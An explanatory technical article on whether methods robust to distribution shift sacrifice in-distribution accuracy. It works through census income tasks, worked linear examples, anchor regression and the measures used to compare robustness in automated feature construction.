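# Does robustness to distribution shift cost in-distribution accuracy? The evidence, and how to separate the two in automated feature construction

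## Constructed features, distribution shift and the two test scores

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model learned from and the data people later apply it to. It can arise when one hospital adopts a model trained on another hospital's patients, or when a lender keeps using a model fitted to the previous year's applicants. Predictions often get worse in such cases, and machine learning researchers have proposed many "robust" methods, whose predictions worsen less. A long-standing worry is that robust methods may gain stability by accepting a lower score on data like the training data, and that some may look stable only because they learned less.

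The worry applies directly to automated feature construction, also called automated feature engineering, in which a program searches for new input variables that make a model more accurate. The program may try thousands of variables and keep the ones that raise a score, which is normally computed on data from a single source.

### A table, a target and a model

As an example, *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) turns the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, into a set of prediction tasks. In one task, ACSIncome, each row describes a working person over the age of 16. Ten columns hold the features, the model's input variables: age, class of worker (private employee, federal employee, self-employed and so on), education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship to the head of the household, usual weekly hours, sex and race.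 Another column holds the target, which is 1 if the person earns more than $50,000 a year and 0 otherwise.

The downstream model is whatever predictor an analyst trains on the features. For tables this is often gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Ding and colleagues measured an accuracy of 79.7% for boosted trees and 77.1% for logistic regression, a linear model, on the 2018 data for the whole country (about 1.66 million rows). A constant predictor, which always gives the most common answer, reaches 63.1%, so boosted trees gain 16.6 percentage points by using the ten columns.

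A constructed feature is a new column computed from existing ones. An operator, such as a logarithm, product or ratio, takes one or two columns and returns another. Some operators work on groups. For example, a column with the average weekly hours in each occupation would let a model compare a person's hours with those of others in the same occupation. A decision tree splits on one column at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a ratio of two columns, but only one if the ratio is already a column.

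### The search loop

Most systems for automated feature construction repeat the same few steps:

1. Apply operators to the existing features to produce candidates.
2. Add one or more candidates to the table and train the downstream model on one part of the rows.
3. Score the model on a second part, the validation data.
4. Keep the candidates that raised the score, and start again from the enlarged table.

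Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenFE*, write the goal of the search as a formula:

$$\max_{S \subseteq A(T)} \; E\big(L(D_{tr},\, T+S),\; D_{vld},\; T+S\big)$$

Here T is the original set of features, A(T) is the set of all candidates the operators can produce from it, and S is the set of candidates the search selects. The learning algorithm L trains a model on the training rows D_tr, using the original and selected features together. E is the model's score on the validation rows D_vld, and the best selection is the one with the highest E.

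There are too many possible selections to try them all. With m features and d operators that take two inputs, a single round yields about d × m² candidates, which can mean millions for a table with hundreds of columns. Each further round multiplies the number again. In *The autofeat Python Library for Automated Feature Engineering and Selection*, Horn, Pack and Rieger (2019) start with three features and get about 20 new ones after the first step, about 750 after the second and more than 4,000 after the third.

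Methods differ mainly in how they handle this. Traditional methods generate many candidate features and then prune them. AutoFeat, a library by Horn and colleagues, generates a large pool of non-linear features and keeps the few with nonzero weights in a sparse linear model. OpenFE enumerates candidates, ranks them by how much each reduces the error left by the original features, and then ranks the remaining candidates again alongside those features.

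A second family uses reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and reward. *Group-wise Reinforcement Feature Generation for Optimal and Explainable Representation Space Reconstruction* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents GRFG, the best-known relevant example. Three agents choose a group of features, an operation and a second group, and their reward depends partly on the downstream score.

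More recent systems use a language model to generate candidates. *Evolutionary Large Language Model for Automated Feature Transformation* (Gong, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) describes ELLM-FT, which gives Llama-2-13B earlier feature sets ranked by score and uses it to generate a better one. LLM-FE (2025) also combines a language model with evolutionary search.

Schäfer, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?*, surveyed 53 methods and found code for 27, so the methods are not always easy to check. They also warn that some methods use the test rows, without their labels, to construct features, and that many papers compare these methods with ones that don't. This difference matters more under distribution shift, because the unlabelled test rows contain information about the new population.

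### Why the loop keeps patterns that do not travel

The formula above uses only training and validation rows, which in ordinary practice are random parts of one table. Suppose the table covers California, where longer hours go with higher pay, as they probably do in most places. Suppose also that people born in a certain country cluster in a well-paid Californian industry. A feature that combines place of birth with occupation then raises the validation score, because the validation rows are Californian too. The search favors whichever pattern adds more to the score, even if that pattern holds only in California.

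*Explanation Shift* (2023) compared how much each column contributed to an income model's predictions in California in 2014 and in other states in 2018. The difference was clearest for Kansas, mainly because of place of birth. This makes place of birth worth watching as a possible cause of lost accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that it is one, because a column's contribution can change without lowering accuracy.

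Ordinary overfitting is a different failure, though easily confused with this one. Horn and colleagues ran three rounds of AutoFeat on a medical table with 442 patients and ten features. The program generated 32,161 candidate features and kept 16. The resulting model had an R² of 0.638 on its training data and −12.4 on test data, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The features had captured chance patterns in a small sample, so the model failed even on new patients from the same source. The Californian birthplace pattern would pass that test because it is real in California, and only data from elsewhere can show that it is local.

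A careful protocol therefore protects against only the first failure. Zhang and colleagues point out that some earlier studies used no held-out test set. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning search that uses an estimate of which features influence the target. For its main benchmarks, it divides the data into three parts, one for building features, one for choosing among them and one for the final test. This split makes the benchmark scores more trustworthy, but all three parts still come from the same distribution.

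Constructed features could make a model more or less fragile under distribution shift, and there are arguments for both. In *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning*, Ying, Gong and colleagues (2025) observe that features learned in training can fail at test time, and they design their system, SAFT, around that problem. In *Learned Feature Importance Scores for Automated Feature Engineering*, Dong, Arik and colleagues (2024) argue that feature engineering can be especially useful when shifts are severe, because flexible models tend to overfit noise and spurious correlations, while a well-chosen transformation brings in knowledge about the task. The two positions are compatible, since a feature that encodes something true of the task everywhere should still help on shifted data, but the validation score alone is not enough to identify such features.

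### Two scores and three kinds of shift

A model's in-distribution (ID) score is its performance on held-out data from the same distribution as its training data, such as other Californians if it was trained on Californians. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) score is its performance on data from a different distribution, such as Texans, or Californians four years later.

An OOD score depends on the model and on which two populations are compared. The census tasks cover 50 states and Puerto Rico over five years, which makes 255 distributions, and *ShapShift* (2026) counts 32,385 possible pairs for each task. When Ding and colleagues trained on one state and tested on the others, accuracy could rise or fall, so the OOD score is not always lower than the in-distribution score. When they trained on national data from 2014 and tested on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly.

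X denotes the features and Y the target. Their joint distribution is the product of P(X), which describes the kinds of people in the population, and P(Y|X), the chance that a person with given features has a high income. Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift by what changes.

**Covariate shift** changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). The new state might have more farm workers and fewer programmers, but a farm worker of a given age, education and so on has the same chance of earning over $50,000 as in the original state. A model that estimated those chances correctly is still correct in the new state, but its accuracy can fall if more people there have chances close to 50%.

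**Label shift** changes the proportions of the target, here the share of people earning above $50,000. In its strict form, high earners have the same mix of features in both states, and so do low earners. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a high income then differ between the states by the same factor for everyone. A model trained in the richer state predicts too many high incomes in the poorer one, and an analyst who knows the new proportions can correct its predictions.

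**Conditional shift**, also called concept shift, changes P(Y|X) itself, and usually not by one common factor. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) notes that California and Puerto Rico differ substantially in their economies, job markets and living costs. A forty-year-old teacher who works forty hours a week might earn more than $50,000 in California and less in Puerto Rico. Californian data alone, however much of it there is, cannot show how likely such a teacher is to earn that much in Puerto Rico.

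Real distribution shifts seldom fit a single category. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) reports that both P(X) and P(Y|X) change between New York and South Dakota. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) found that census shifts across places and years satisfy the assumptions of covariate shift or label shift only approximately. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) uses state-to-state income data as a stress test because it is unclear in advance which model of shift fits. Any argument that a method must be robust because P(Y|X) stays fixed therefore holds at best roughly for census data.

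### Macro-F1 and 1-RAE

Papers on feature construction mostly report two scores, one for each type of task.

For classification they use the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low whenever either is low. Precision is the share of the model's "above $50,000" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of people above $50,000 whom the model identifies. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The constant predictor for the census task has an accuracy of 63.1% but a macro-F1 of 0.387, because its F1 is 0.774 on the common class (precision 0.631, recall 1) and 0 on the other.

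For regression, where the target is a number such as income in dollars, the usual score is 1-RAE, or one minus the relative absolute error:

$$1\text{-RAE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{\sum_i |y_i - \bar{y}|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the model's absolute errors, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute errors from always predicting the mean. If three people earn $30,000, $50,000 and $100,000, the mean is $60,000, and always predicting it gives a total error of $80,000. A model that predicts $40,000, $50,000 and $80,000 has a total error of $30,000, so its 1-RAE is 1 − 30/80, or 0.625. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the mean scores 0, and models with a larger total error than that score below 0.

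Both scores depend on the test population as well as the model. If incomes in the new state are closer together, the denominator of RAE shrinks, and the same errors in dollars give a lower 1-RAE. If high earners are rarer there, precision on that class tends to fall even when the model separates the two groups as well as before.

### The question in two parts

Suppose two income models are trained on data from California. The first is right for 80% of people there and 70% in Ohio, and the second for 73% and 70%. The second is more robust by any of the usual formulas for degradation, because its accuracy falls by three points rather than ten. But it is no more accurate in Ohio and less accurate in California. A constant predictor is the extreme case, because its accuracy doesn't fall wherever the share of high earners is the same as in California.

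The first question is whether methods that lose less accuracy under shift also score lower without it. Pairs of ID and OOD scores can answer that if the comparison is fair. If these methods do score lower, the next question is whether the lower ID score explains the smaller loss. The second model above may have underfitted, meaning that it failed to learn patterns that its training data support, and so had less to lose. A third model with 77% in California and 74% in Ohio would be different. It gives up three points in California and gains four in Ohio, as one would expect if it had dropped patterns that hold only in California. Such a model trades ID accuracy for robustness, and some users would gladly accept that trade.

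Malarkkan and colleagues report that CAFE has a higher average ID score than its rivals and a smaller loss. They conclude that its robustness is "not achieved by underfitting or reduced expressivity". The higher ID score is good evidence against underfitting, at least relative to the methods compared, but weaker evidence against reduced expressivity. A less expressive model or feature set can represent a narrower range of functions, which may leave the ID score unchanged, or even raise it if the wider range led to overfitting.

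## When robustness must cost accuracy: a worked linear example

Whether a stable model must lose in-distribution accuracy depends on what changes between the two populations and on what the features contain. We can calculate the loss exactly in a linear example with two features, and small changes to the example show when the loss disappears.

### Income, occupation and spending

Let Y be a person's income, X1 the typical income in their occupation and X2 their spending, each as a deviation from its average. Suppose that

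$$Y = X_1 + e, \qquad X_2 = Y + u$$

Here e is the part of income that occupation does not explain, and u is the part of spending that income does not explain. X1, e and u are independent with mean 0. X1 and e have variance 1, and u has variance s², which is 1 in the training population. Only s² differs between populations. For example, people in another population might save and borrow more, which loosens the link between income and spending and makes s² larger.

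X1 is a causal feature because occupation influences income, and X2 (spending) is an effect of income. A feature search that tries subtraction will construct z = X2 − X1, which is how much more a person spends than their occupation would suggest. Substituting the equations gives z = e + u, so z is a noisy measurement of the part of income that X1 misses.

Now take the predictors X1 + w·z, where the weight w expresses how far to trust z. The prediction error is (1 − w)e − wu, and since e and u are independent, the mean squared error is

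$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 s^2$$

The first term is the part of e that the predictor does not capture, and the second is the noise that z adds. Fixing the weight of X1 at 1 is optimal, because any other weight a would add (1 − a)² to the error at every s². The best w is 1/(1 + s²), which is 0.5 in training and 0.1 at s² = 9.

| Predictor | s² = 1 (training) | s² = 2 | s² = 3 | s² = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
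| Constant (always the average) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| X1 alone (w = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| w = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| w = 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

A search that starts from X1 keeps z because adding it halves the validation error. Whether keeping z is a mistake depends on the size of the shift. At s² = 2, the shift raises the error of the full predictor (w = 0.5) by half and leaves the error of X1 alone unchanged. The full predictor still has the lower error in both populations, even though X1 alone looks better on measures of how much accuracy is lost under shift, such as relative drop.

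The two predictors perform equally well at s² = 3. Above that value, choosing between them involves a trade-off, and at s² = 9 the full predictor does worse than the constant predictor.

An analyst can also choose other weights. For a training population with s² = 1 and a test population with s² = 9, the weights from 0.1 to 0.5 form a frontier, along which reducing w raises the error in training and lowers it under shift. The predictor with w = 0.1 Pareto-dominates X1 alone, with an error of 0.82 against 1 in training and 0.90 against 1 under shift. In general, a positive weight w beats X1 alone as long as s² is below 2/w − 1, which is 3 for w = 0.5 and 19 for w = 0.1. Dropping the effect of income altogether is therefore sensible only if the shift could be very large.

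The example also shows the difference between trading accuracy for robustness and underfitting. The predictor 0.29·X1 + 0.5·z makes too little use of occupation, and its training error is about 1, the same as that of X1 alone. At s² = 9 its error is 3. Both predictors have about twice the lowest achievable training error, so the ID score can't be used to distinguish them, but only the predictor that uses X1 alone gains stability in exchange for the lost accuracy.

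### When robustness is free

The trade-off in the example comes from a change in P(Y|X1, X2). A person who spends more than their occupation suggests probably has a high income when s² is 1, but the same gap is much weaker evidence when s² is 9. P(Y|X1) is the same in both populations, so an analyst who used only X1 would face no shift. Adding z creates a conditional shift, so the kind of shift depends on the feature set as well as on the two populations.

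If P(Y|X) stays the same for all the features in use, the trade-off can vanish. The predictor with the lowest mean squared error gives the average Y for each value of X, which depends only on P(Y|X). The same function is therefore best in both populations, even if their distributions of X differ. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) gives the corresponding result for maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting models. If the model class contains the true P(Y|X), ordinary fitting leads to the best model for the test population too. Otherwise, the best models for the two populations can differ drastically.

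Some research on robustness assumes that one predictor can be optimal in every population. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, define finding such a predictor as the goal of domain generalisation (training on several populations to do well on unseen ones). To make that possible, they assume that each input identifies the cause that produced it, unless the possible causes all give the label the same probabilities. This seems reasonable for clear photographs, where the object that determines the label is visible. It fails in the income example, where the same occupation and spending can come from a high e with a low u or the reverse. Spending is useful but risky there because it is a proxy for e, which was not measured. A column that recorded e would remove the trade-off completely, because X1 + e predicts income without error at any s².

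A model that is too simple brings the trade-off back even under pure covariate shift. Suppose that Y = X² exactly in both populations, so P(Y|X) does not change. In the training population, X is 0 for 50% of people, 1 for 40% and 2 for 10%. In the test population, X is 0 for 10%, 1 for 40% and 2 for 50%. The best straight line for the training population has a mean squared error of 0.18 there and 0.50 in the test population. The best line for the test population has an error of 0.18 there and 0.50 in the training population. No straight line fits all three values of X exactly, so the best line depends on how common each value is.

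Adding the constructed feature X² removes the trade-off in this example, because a linear model then has an error of 0 in both populations. A search would keep X² because it lowers validation error. The search in the income example kept z for the same reason, although z introduced a trade-off.

Importance weighting is the standard correction when the model stays too simple. It weights each training row by how common its features are in the test population relative to the training population. In this example, rows with X = 2 get a weight of 5 and rows with X = 0 get a weight of 1/5, which yields the best line for the test population. But a few very large weights can make the estimates erratic. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, therefore raise the weights to a range of exponents, from 0 (ordinary least squares) to 1 (full weighting), and average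 the resulting models. In the example, an exponent of one half gives a line with an error of about 0.25 in both populations. Like w, the exponent sets a point between the best model for one population and the best for the other.

Researchers disagree about how often models are too simple in practice. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) argues that modern models have so many parameters that they come close to containing the truth. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* in effect argues that misspecification also occurs with flexible, nonparametric models. Boosted trees could learn a curve as simple as X² if the training data covered it. But if no training row had X = 2, nothing in the data would distinguish X² from X, which are equal at 0 and 1. *A causal framework for distribution generalization*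 (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that strong assumptions about the shape of the function are necessary whenever test inputs fall outside the training range.

### Causal predictors and the worst case

In the income example, the error of any predictor with w ≠ 0 grows without limit as s² grows, while the error of X1 alone stays at 1. If s² could be anything, X1 alone would be the minimax predictor, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case error.

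Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a general version. They call a set of features invariant if the distribution of Y given those features is the same in every population. The best predictor built on an invariant set has the lowest worst-case error over all populations that share that conditional distribution. The direct causes of Y form such a set as long as nothing intervenes on Y itself. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, study linear systems in which shifts act on the features but leave Y's own equation unchanged. They prove that for any coefficients other than the causal ones, some sequence of shifts drives the error to infinity.

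These theorems do not make a general case for causal features, though they are sometimes read that way, partly because the worst case over unlimited shifts may have little to do with the shifts that occur. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also study average error, in a model close to the income example, where an effect of Y depends on Y with a strength that varies between populations. If that strength averages zero, using only the invariant features is at least as good on average as fitting all features to the pooled data. If the average is not zero, their proof requires the strength to vary enough, much as X1 alone needs s² to exceed 3.

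The theorems also require that the way Y depends on its causes stays fixed. Suppose that s² remains 1 but occupation explains less of income in the new population, so that e has variance 4. The error of X1 alone then rises from 1 to 4, while the full predictor's error rises only from 0.5 to 1.25. The causal predictor is less accurate in both populations and less stable. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result when the shift acts on a hidden common cause of X and Y. The direct causal effect predicts worse than ordinary least squares at every size of shift the paper plots.

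An analyst cannot determine from training data whether the condition holds. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that the analyst can test invariance across the training populations but must assume that it extends to a new population.

### Anchor regression: choosing how much to pay

The causal predictor is often too conservative, and least squares often relies too heavily on the training distribution, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose a method that covers the range between them. It needs an anchor, a variable that records a source of variation in the training data, such as the region or hospital each row came from.

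In a variant of the income example, the training rows come from two regions of equal size. Spending is one unit higher than before in one region (A = 1) and one unit lower in the other (A = −1), so X2 = Y + u + A, with s² fixed at 1. In a new region, spending is t units higher than before. The error of the predictor X1 + w·z there is (1 − w)² + w²(1 + t²), the same as in the first table with s² = 1 + t².

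Anchor regression chooses coefficients b to minimise

$$E\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\, E\big[(P_A r)^2\big], \qquad r = Y - X^\top b$$

Here r is the residual, the part of Y that the predictor gets wrong, and P_A r is its average within each region. The first term measures errors within regions, and the second measures each region's average error, weighted by γ. In the example the first term is (1 − w)² + w² and the second is γw², so their sum is smallest at w = 1/(2 + γ).

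Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove in their main theorem that this penalised error equals the largest error over all shifts up to a size set by γ, in the directions the training data already vary. In the example, these are the shifts with t² ≤ γ.

| γ | Weight w | Error in the two training regions | Largest error for t² up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 1 (least squares) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.44 |
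| 8 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| ∞ (causal) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Least squares has the lowest error in the training regions because it minimizes that error. Raising γ from 1 to 8 increases that error by 0.16 and reduces the largest error under shift by 0.54. Raising γ further increases both errors, and helps only if shifts beyond t² = 8 are possible.

Hidden variables, like effects of Y, can create such trade-offs. In the main example of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a hidden variable raises both the single feature X and the target. Least squares gives X a coefficient of about 1.66, although its causal effect is 1, because X also carries information about the hidden variable. When they shift X by 1.8, their equations give a mean squared error of 5.00 with the causal coefficient, 4.66 with least squares and 4.24 with the best coefficient between the two.

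The method also lets an analyst check whether robustness will reduce in-distribution accuracy. If γ = 0 and γ = ∞ give the same coefficients, every value between them does too, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the error then stays constant under shifts of any size in the observed directions. They call this anchor stability. In the income example, w falls from 0.5 to 0 over this range, so the analyst can tell from the training data alone that protection against these shifts will reduce in-distribution accuracy.

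However, anchor regression only responds to differences in averages. If the two regions differed in s² instead, as in the original example, the average residual would be zero in both for every w, and γ would have no effect. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) extends the method to such cases by comparing the regions' mean squared errors. With s² = 1 in one region and 2 in the other, the errors differ by w². Adding eight times that difference to the error in the first region gives (1 − w)² + 9w², which is the error in an unseen population with s² = 9. But the calculation requires two training populations that differ in the same way as the future one. A feature search on a table from a single source cannot make this comparison.

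The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in real data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather, with the day as anchor. As γ grew, errors fell on the days that were hardest to predict and rose slightly on the easiest ones. At the 90th percentile of daily error, a γ of about 2 worked best, reducing the error by 10% compared with least squares.

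Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, extended the method to boosted trees and applied it to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. They trained on some databases and tested on others. One task was to predict creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With a well-chosen γ, the boosted trees' error fell by around 1% on four of the test databases and by around 3% on the most dissimilar one, from a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are modest but not negligible, since for some databases a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many of them to match the improvement.

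Choosing γ proved difficult. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and picked the γ that gave the best predictions on it, usually between 1 and 4. Those values worked well for hospitals similar to the training ones but were too low for the most dissimilar. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the shifts stay within the range the analyst allowed for, the compromise predictor's worst-case error is never higher than the causal predictor's. Outside that range, it can be higher. An analyst who chose w = 0.1 to guard against s² = 9 would still do better than with X1 alone up to s² = 19, but worse beyond it.

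## How a loss under shift is measured and compared

Papers on robustness often combine a method's ID and OOD scores into a single number. They do this in several ways, and a method can rank first on one measure and last on another.

Suppose two methods predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Method A has an accuracy of 0.80 in distribution and 0.70 out of distribution, and method B has 0.70 and 0.66. A constant predictor scores 0.60 on both tests, because 60% of people in each population earn $50,000 or less. A is more accurate than B in both populations, so an analyst who cares about accuracy has no reason to choose B, yet B scores better on most measures of robustness.

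### Gaps, drops and ratios

The simplest measures use only the two scores:

$$\text{shift gap} = \text{OOD} - \text{ID}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{ID} - \text{OOD}}{\text{ID}}, \qquad \text{retention ratio} = \frac{\text{OOD}}{\text{ID}}$$

The shift gap is −0.10 for A and −0.04 for B. The relative drop is 12.5% for A and 5.7% for B. The retention ratio, which Malarkkan and colleagues call the robust ratio, is one minus the relative drop, so it adds no information. The constant predictor has a perfect value on all three measures.

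A chance-adjusted ratio first subtracts the constant predictor's score, c, on each test:

$$\text{chance-adjusted ratio} = \frac{\text{OOD} - c_{\text{OOD}}}{\text{ID} - c_{\text{ID}}}$$

This is the share of a method's advantage over the constant predictor that remains after the shift. It is 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 for A and 0.06/0.10 = 0.60 for B. A therefore loses half of its advantage, although its relative drop is only 12.5%.

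The adjustment also prevents a method from looking more robust just because some of its predictions are replaced with a constant answer. Suppose we toss a coin for each person and give A's prediction on heads and the constant answer on tails. This mixture has an accuracy of 0.70 in distribution and 0.65 out of distribution, so its relative drop is only 7.1%, even though it uses only what A had already learned. Its chance-adjusted ratio is 0.50, the same as A's, because the coin halves A's advantage over the constant predictor both in and out of distribution. B's OOD accuracy is one point higher than the mixture's. However, the ratio is unstable for methods that barely beat the constant predictor and undefined for the constant predictor itself.

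Some measures compare a method with a reference model instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption c, they added up a classifier's error rates E over the severities s and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. The relative version subtracts each network's error on clean images first:

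$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s \big(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_s \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

A network's final scores are the averages of its 15 corruption errors and its 15 relative corruption errors. Lower is better for both.

The income example has one "corruption" at one severity, and A can replace AlexNet as the baseline. B's corruption error is then 0.34/0.30, or 113%, which correctly reflects that B makes more errors than A in the new population. Its relative corruption error is 0.04/0.10, or 40%, which reflects only that B's errors increase less than A's.

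The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. ResNet-50, a later network, has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mean corruption error is 76.7%, so it handles corrupted images better than AlexNet, but its mean relative corruption error is 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from higher general accuracy and hardly at all from robustness itself.

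### Effective and relative robustness

A fall of ten points may be large or small for a model that starts at 0.80, depending on what other models with the same ID accuracy lose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure robustness against a baseline of ordinary models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect many models trained on the same data without any technique meant to make them robust. Taori and colleagues used 78.
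2. Convert each model's ID and OOD accuracy to log-odds with the function logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).
3. Fit a straight line to the converted points, with slope w and intercept b.
4. Use the line to predict a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, and subtract the prediction from the actual OOD accuracy.

The result is the model's effective robustness, ρ. With expit as the inverse of logit, the formula is

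$$\rho = \text{OOD} - \beta(\text{ID}), \qquad \beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

The conversion helps because accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, so a straight line through the raw accuracies can hold only over a limited range. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses a closely related conversion, the probit, and reports that lines fit much more precisely to accuracies converted either way than to raw accuracies.

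Suppose the line for the income example has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. The shift then multiplies an ordinary model's odds of being right by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. A's in-distribution odds are 4 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 2.43 to 1 under shift, or an accuracy of 0.708. A's actual accuracy is 0.70, so its effective robustness is about −0.01. The line predicts an accuracy of 0.586 for B. B's actual accuracy is 0.66, so its effective robustness is about 0.07.

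The same line predicts a loss of 3 points for an ordinary model that starts at 0.95 and 11 points for one that starts at 0.70. Shift gaps are therefore hard to compare between models with different ID scores, even when none of them is unusually robust.

A method can have high effective robustness simply because it has learned less. In the example, the constant predictor has the highest value, 0.12, because the line predicts an accuracy of only 0.476 under shift for a model with an in-distribution accuracy of 0.60. The coin-toss mixture has 0.06, nearly as much as B.

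Taori and colleagues warn that a technique can raise effective robustness while lowering both in-distribution and OOD accuracy. They add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy of a model with the technique minus that of the same model without it. They consider a technique useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive. If B is A with such a technique added, the technique's relative robustness is 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04, so it does not meet this condition.

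| Measure | A | B | Half A, half constant | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| OOD accuracy | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Shift gap | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Relative drop | 12.5% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Retention ratio | 0.875 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Chance-adjusted ratio | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | undefined |
| Corruption error (A = 100%) | 100% | 113% | 117% | 133% |
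| Relative corruption error (A = 100%) | 100% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Effective robustness | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Relative robustness (compared with A) | 0 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Only OOD accuracy, corruption error and relative robustness rank A first for the new population. All three depend on the OOD score and give no credit for a low in-distribution score.

Real methods can show the same pattern as B. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to cause errors. On a test of how well predictions hold up across neighboring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their average relative robustness, reported for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 points.

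Effective robustness can also fall while accuracy rises both in distribution and under shift. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, observed this late in the fine-tuning of pretrained image models on a new task. A decline in effective robustness is therefore not necessarily a reason to stop training.

The measure is also useful only when the line fits well. It does on many image benchmarks, but Miller and colleagues found an exception in tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, where models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, reports poor fits for several tabular datasets, especially where conditional shift caused most of the loss. With so much scatter, a model can lie far above the line without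 having any unusual property.

### Separating the starting point from the loss

A method's OOD score is its ID score plus its shift gap. The difference between two methods under shift therefore has two parts:

$$\text{OOD}_B - \text{OOD}_A = (\text{ID}_B - \text{ID}_A) + (\text{gap}_B - \text{gap}_A)$$

For A and B, this is −0.04 = −0.10 + 0.06. B scores ten points lower than A in distribution and loses six points fewer under shift, so it still scores four points lower on the shifted data.

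The identity also distinguishes between models that have the same gap. In the earlier example of California and Ohio, both alternatives lost seven points fewer than the original model. For the alternative with 73% accuracy in California, the identity gives 0 = −7 + 7, so it is as accurate in Ohio as the original. For the one with 77%, the identity gives 4 = −3 + 7, so it is four points more accurate in Ohio than the original.

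The identity holds for any four numbers, so it doesn't show that its two terms have separate causes. In particular, it doesn't show that B lost ten points by learning less and regained six by being robust. In the coin-toss mixture, where −0.05 = −0.10 + 0.05, randomly replacing A's answers produces both terms. A smaller gap can thus be a side effect of a lower ID score.

One way to investigate the cause is to weaken A, for instance by using fewer training rows or shallower trees, until its ID accuracy is also 0.70. If its OOD accuracy is then about 0.66, learning less is enough to explain B's smaller gap. If it is well below 0.66, B has some other property that helps under shift. The baseline line in effective robustness serves a similar purpose, but it is based on a collection of ordinary models instead of weakened versions of A.

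A positive first term is easier to interpret. If a method has both a higher ID score and a smaller gap, a lower starting score cannot explain the smaller gap.

### A reference model trained on the target

A score can fall because the model transfers badly or because the new population is harder to predict for any model. To separate the two, an analyst can train a reference model on data from the target population and test it there. With R as the reference model's score, A's loss splits as follows:

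$$\text{ID}_A - \text{OOD}_A = (\text{ID}_A - R) + (R - \text{OOD}_A)$$

If R is 0.73, seven of A's ten lost points come from a harder target and three from poor transfer. No method restricted to the same features and type of model could be expected to recover the seven points.

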